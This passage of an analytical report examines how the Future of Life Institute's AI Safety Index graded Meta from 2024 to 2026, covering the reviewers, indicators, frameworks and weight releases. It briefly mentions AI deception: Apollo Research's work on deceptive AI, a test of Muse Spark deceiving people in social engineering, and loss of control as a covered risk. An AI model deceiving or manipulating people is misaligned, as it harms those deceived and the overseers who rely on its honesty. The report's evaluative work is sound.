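The reviewers, whom FLI calls independent, chose the grades, but FLI chose almost everything they worked with: the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the definitions of the grades. An error or omission in the evidence could therefore influence several reviewers at once. For example, the evidence listed "No" for Meta under autonomy and persuasion, omitting relevant tests.

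FLI also had a stake in some of what it asked the panel to grade. It campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, and the transparency domain rewarded companies whose leaders had warned about them. In that domain, which put xAI ahead of Meta, FLI presented Musk's signature on its own 2023 pause letter as evidence in xAI's favour. FLI could easily have left the signature out, since it was only one item among several and Musk would probably have got credit for his other warnings without it.

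The report includes no declarations of interest with the reviewers' biographies, and the biographies don't show whether any reviewer had received grants from FLI, advised it or signed its letters. This is a gap in FLI's disclosure, but it isn't evidence of bias. The only connection to a graded company in the biographies is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's past time as a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. With about six people grading each domain, a single past connection is unlikely to have had much effect on the grades.

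The reviewers' shared opinions could matter more than their personal ties. Revanur and Krueger were advocates as well as reviewers. Russell commented on the Future of Life Institute's website that current AI technology might never support the necessary safety guarantees. The institute's definition of an A for Existential Safety Strategy required "strong quantitative guarantees", so on Russell's view no company could have earned that grade with today's methods.

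Such strict standards would lower every company's grades, so they can't by themselves explain why Meta came last. In the transparency domain, however, Meta's opposition to regulation was itself a reason for a low grade. A panel with more people sceptical of catastrophic risk might have been more lenient.

FLI answers that it prefers academics and nonprofit leaders as graders, and those it used volunteered for the task. This is a sensible precaution, since a Google DeepMind employee could hardly have graded Meta credibly. It limits commercial conflicts of interest but does not ensure a range of views about AI risk.

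FLI's stronger defence is that it published the grading sheets, xAI's and Zhipu AI's survey answers, and Meta's email, so readers who distrust the panel can check most of the evidence themselves. FLI also acknowledged that the index did not cover every aspect of responsible AI development, and it invited suggestions for the next edition's indicators.

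## What the later editions show: Meta's grades from 2025 to 2026

FLI has published three more editions of the index, and Meta's score has risen in each. Its overall grade rose from an F to a D in July 2025, stayed at a D in December 2025 and rose to a D+ in July 2026. FLI calls the index biannual, but at the start of December 2026 the July edition was still the newest on FLI's home page.

| Meta's grades | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
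|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk Assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing (in 2024, Transparency & Communication) | F | D | D- | D+ |

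Meta's D+ was as close a call as the original F. A D+ starts at 1.30, so Meta would probably have received a D if one reviewer had graded it a full letter lower in one domain.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth mainly because xAI and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) dropped below it. It would have come fourth in July 2026 even with the 1.10 it scored in December 2025. Comparing all the companies' overall scores also helps to separate changes at Meta from changes in the index.

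| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
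| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

In July 2026 xAI got an F with a score of 0.65, the same as Meta's in 2024. This time Meta returned the survey, and xAI, for the first time, did not.

### July 2025: a new framework and a new index

Meta gained 0.41 points between December 2024 and July 2025, more than it gained over the next two editions combined. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gained an average of 0.50 over the same period, and only Zhipu AI's score fell. Either all five companies improved or the grading became more lenient, so Meta's first D is weak evidence that it was catching up.

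According to its July 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute added DeepSeek to the index, reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and cut the survey from 85 questions to 34, concentrating on whistleblowing, outside testing and companies' internal use of their own models. The indicators no longer included carbon offsets, on which Meta had done well.

Most of Meta's 0.41-point gain came from two domains, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing. Together they contributed at least 0.32 points, based on the lowest scores that Meta's new letter grades allow.

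The improvement in Safety Frameworks was mostly real. By July 2025 Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework and xAI had published a draft, and both rose from an F to a D+. FLI had also changed its indicators for this domain, but Zhipu AI, which still had no framework, stayed at an F.

FLI renamed the old transparency domain "Information Sharing" and changed most of what it covered. The new indicators included whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it reports serious incidents to governments. FLI also dropped the survey penalty and made survey participation one indicator among several, for reviewers to weigh as they liked. Meta did not return the survey that summer, but its grade still rose from a zero to a D. Anthropic didn't return it either and got an A-, so ignoring FLI's questions no longer lowered a company's grade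 much.

The new domain's indicators matched its name more closely, which partly answers the objection to Meta's zero in 2024. But they left out Meta's best evidence of openness, its score on Stanford's transparency index, and FLI still asked whether a company's leaders acknowledge extreme risks. Meta's gain in this domain probably came more from the new scoring than from anything Meta disclosed.

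### Where FLI counted lobbying

In July 2025 FLI moved lobbying from the transparency domain to Governance & Accountability, and by December 2025 it had moved lobbying back. When lobbying left Governance & Accountability, grades in that domain rose for Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies whose lobbying FLI had criticised in 2024, and fell for the other four companies graded in both editions. Meta's Information Sharing grade fell from a D to a D- at the same time.

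FLI also enlarged the panel that autumn, which could have contributed. Still, Meta seems to have lost marks in whichever domain included its lobbying. Lobbying was one of five indicators in its domain in July 2025 and has been one of ten since December 2025, so it probably now counts for less in Meta's overall score.

The December edition also added Alibaba Cloud and raised the number of indicators to 35. Meta's score barely changed, but it fell one place because Z.ai overtook it. Fourth and eighth place were only 0.19 points apart, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta first in its headline about some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, although five of the eight companies had received the same F.

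### Who did the grading

Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur have served on all four panels. Bengio stepped down before July 2025 because of other commitments, and Kasirzadeh could not take part. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an AI alignment group at MIT, joined. Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined in December 2025. By July 2026 Hadfield-Menell and Newman had left, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, had joined.

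These changes can't easily explain Meta's rise in 2025. No reviewer appears to have given Meta more than a D- for Safety Frameworks in 2024. If the five returning reviewers had still given it a D- at best, Hadfield-Menell would have had to give it an A+ to bring a six-person average up to a D+. Some of the returning reviewers must therefore have raised their grades.

An effect from changes in the panel is harder to rule out in 2026, when two people left and one joined. If those who left had been unusually strict with Meta, its average would have risen without any change at the company. But every other company that FLI had graded in December 2025 scored lower in July 2026, so the new panel was not more generous in general.

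### July 2026: what Meta did differently

Meta was the only company whose score rose in that edition, from 1.10 to 1.32. The index had hardly changed. FLI kept all 35 indicators, added two under Current Harms and brought in Mistral. The rise is therefore better evidence of changed conduct than the larger rise a year earlier. But scores can apparently move by half a point for reasons that have little to do with a company's policies. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year without ever publishing a safety framework.

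In April 2026 Meta published a second framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. The panel praised the framework's "strong threat modeling", meaning its analysis of the steps through which a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

Reviewers also complained that Meta kept its risk thresholds undisclosed, gave its board no power over release decisions and narrowed the risks that its framework covers. According to FLI, the framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic and impossible today without general-purpose AI, and if its effects would be immediate or irreversible. This excludes slow harms that people could later reverse and harms that attackers can already cause by other means. The second exclusion rests on the same added-risk argument that Meta had used to defend Llama.

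Meta's testing of its new flagship model, Muse Spark, was also more thorough than the testing the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had found in 2025. FLI's grading sheets describe tests for all three kinds of risk, some of them on a version trained without refusals. This addresses FLI's main criticism of the Llama 3.1 experiments. Several outside organisations took part, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's outside tests ended after its staff had started.

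Despite this, Meta got a D+ in Risk Assessment, the same grade as in 2024. That looks harsh. Under FLI's definitions, a D is for "fragmented assessments" with no external review, and a C is for partial ones with a little external input. But Meta's work did have gaps. It reported no trial comparing people's performance with and without the model, although it had run two such trials for Llama 3.1. No other company reported one for its current flagship either. Reviewers also faulted Meta for leaving out manipulation, although the grading sheets mention a test of how well Muse Spark could deceive people in social engineering attacks. The panel's 2024 complaint about persuasion had a similar weakness.

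FLI lists "bug bounties" that cover catastrophic risks as part of Meta's progress. This is doubtful, because FLI's own grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security flaws, as in 2024, with no update since Muse Spark came out.

### The decision to withhold weights

Meta has stopped publishing weights, at least for its best model, Muse Spark. Publishing them had counted against Meta more than any other practice. The latest open-weight model that FLI recorded was Llama 4 Maverick, which has no safeguards against tampering.

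Meta's own test results gave it a strong reason to be cautious about releasing Muse Spark's weights. It rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons if it had no safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. If someone removed the safeguards from a copy, the lower rating would no longer apply. FLI does not report whether Meta kept the weights private for this reason or for commercial ones.

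Meta's policy still allows open releases. In its framework, Meta asks staff to state at the start whether they plan an internal, limited, controlled, closed or open release for each model. This fits Zuckerberg's 2025 promise to be more selective about open releases, but it leaves Meta free to publish the weights of a future flagship. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Meta had moved on to Muse Spark 1.1 by July 2026, too late for FLI's cut-off of 3 June.

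### Why Current Harms got worse

After Meta stopped publishing open weights, its Current Harms grade fell from a D+ in December 2025 to a D-, the only domain in which it did worse. This suggests that open weights were not the main reason for its D in Current Harms in 2024.

The new indicators are the most likely cause. One covers serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and the other covers military use. FLI reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. For Meta, one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, a $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico, and sexual companion chatbots.

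That verdict is questionable evidence here because the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, while FLI's indicator is supposed to cover incidents involving a company's AI products. The allegations about chatbots are more relevant. In court filings in the same case, the state alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic and sexual companion chatbots despite staff warnings. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the state's account inaccurate and accused it of "cherrypicking documents".

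Missing data may also have hurt Meta. FLI found no results for Muse Spark on any of its four safety benchmarks, but had results for all eight other companies' models. Llama had no such gaps in 2024 because outsiders could easily test it. Meta gave up that advantage along with Llama's risks.

### The weakened pledge to pause

Meta's framework grade rose to a C-, but in the same edition FLI said that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

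FLI gives much less detail about Meta than about the others. It explains that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on its competitors, and that OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements in response to other companies. It says only that one reviewer thought Meta had "also backslided". That may be right, but it doesn't show readers how much Meta changed. The C- suggests that the panel as a whole gave more weight to Meta's fuller framework than to its weaker promise.

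The panel graded Meta more harshly on existential safety, where it has received an F in every edition. Reviewers welcomed Meta's first signs of engagement with the subject, including the framework's provisions on loss of control. But they still judged the industry's efforts, including Meta's, "entirely inadequate", and gave even Anthropic and OpenAI only a D+.

### The survey and Meta's other gains

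Meta first completed FLI's survey for the July 2026 edition. The survey had 35 questions, and five of the nine companies answered it.

Taking part is only one of ten indicators under Information Sharing, where Meta rose from a D- to a D+. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude towards advanced AI risks changed after it reorganised its leadership, but they still described its disclosure record as weak. Meta publishes neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave.

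The survey may have helped Meta more under Governance & Accountability. Three of the four indicators in that domain now concern whistleblowing, as do many of the survey's questions. FLI found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases, a criticism that goes back to the severance agreements in the 2024 sheets.

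### Objections that remain

FLI has fixed some of the problems with the first edition. It now states that the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, and it has replaced the survey penalty. In 2025 it also allowed more time, giving reviewers 15 days to grade and taking another eight to publish. In 2024, grading and publication together took 14 days.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) confirms on its index page that it still keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and it publishes no measure of how much reviewers disagree. FLI printed a numerical score for every domain in 2024, but its July 2026 report gives only letters, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the calculations that showed how narrowly Meta had failed. FLI also doesn't describe any discussion among reviewers or any way for companies to contest a grade, and it doesn't explain why it weights the domains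 equally.

FLI's own campaigning also remains part of the evidence. Since December 2025, one indicator has been whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it publishes no individual declarations. According to his latest biography, Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extreme risks, which in the 2024 index counted in favour of companies whose leaders had signed it.

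### Other ratings

The closest comparison is with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Under measurement, for example, it checks whether the company has set measurable warning signs and tied each one to a safeguard that must be in place once the sign appears.

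SaferAI's ratings are more systematic than FLI's letter grades, but they aren't an independent check on Meta's framework grade. FLI added SaferAI's assessment to its grading sheets in July 2025. A year later it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence again, but its own panel did the scoring. Any agreement between the two therefore comes partly from FLI's use of SaferAI's work. SaferAI also covers only one of FLI's six domains, and it rates what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

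Stanford's transparency index is more independent, and Meta's fall in it is a reason to doubt that the company had become more open by the end of 2025, whatever its Information Sharing grade. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a newer tracker, which compares how AI models behave as autonomous agents, found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst. This supports the panel's general wariness of open models, but it is not evidence about Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has kept private.

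### Company responses

Meta does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the three later grades, so its completed survey is the closest it has come to a reply. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source work. Meta could have made the same objection in 2024, but by 2026 it no longer published the weights of its best model.
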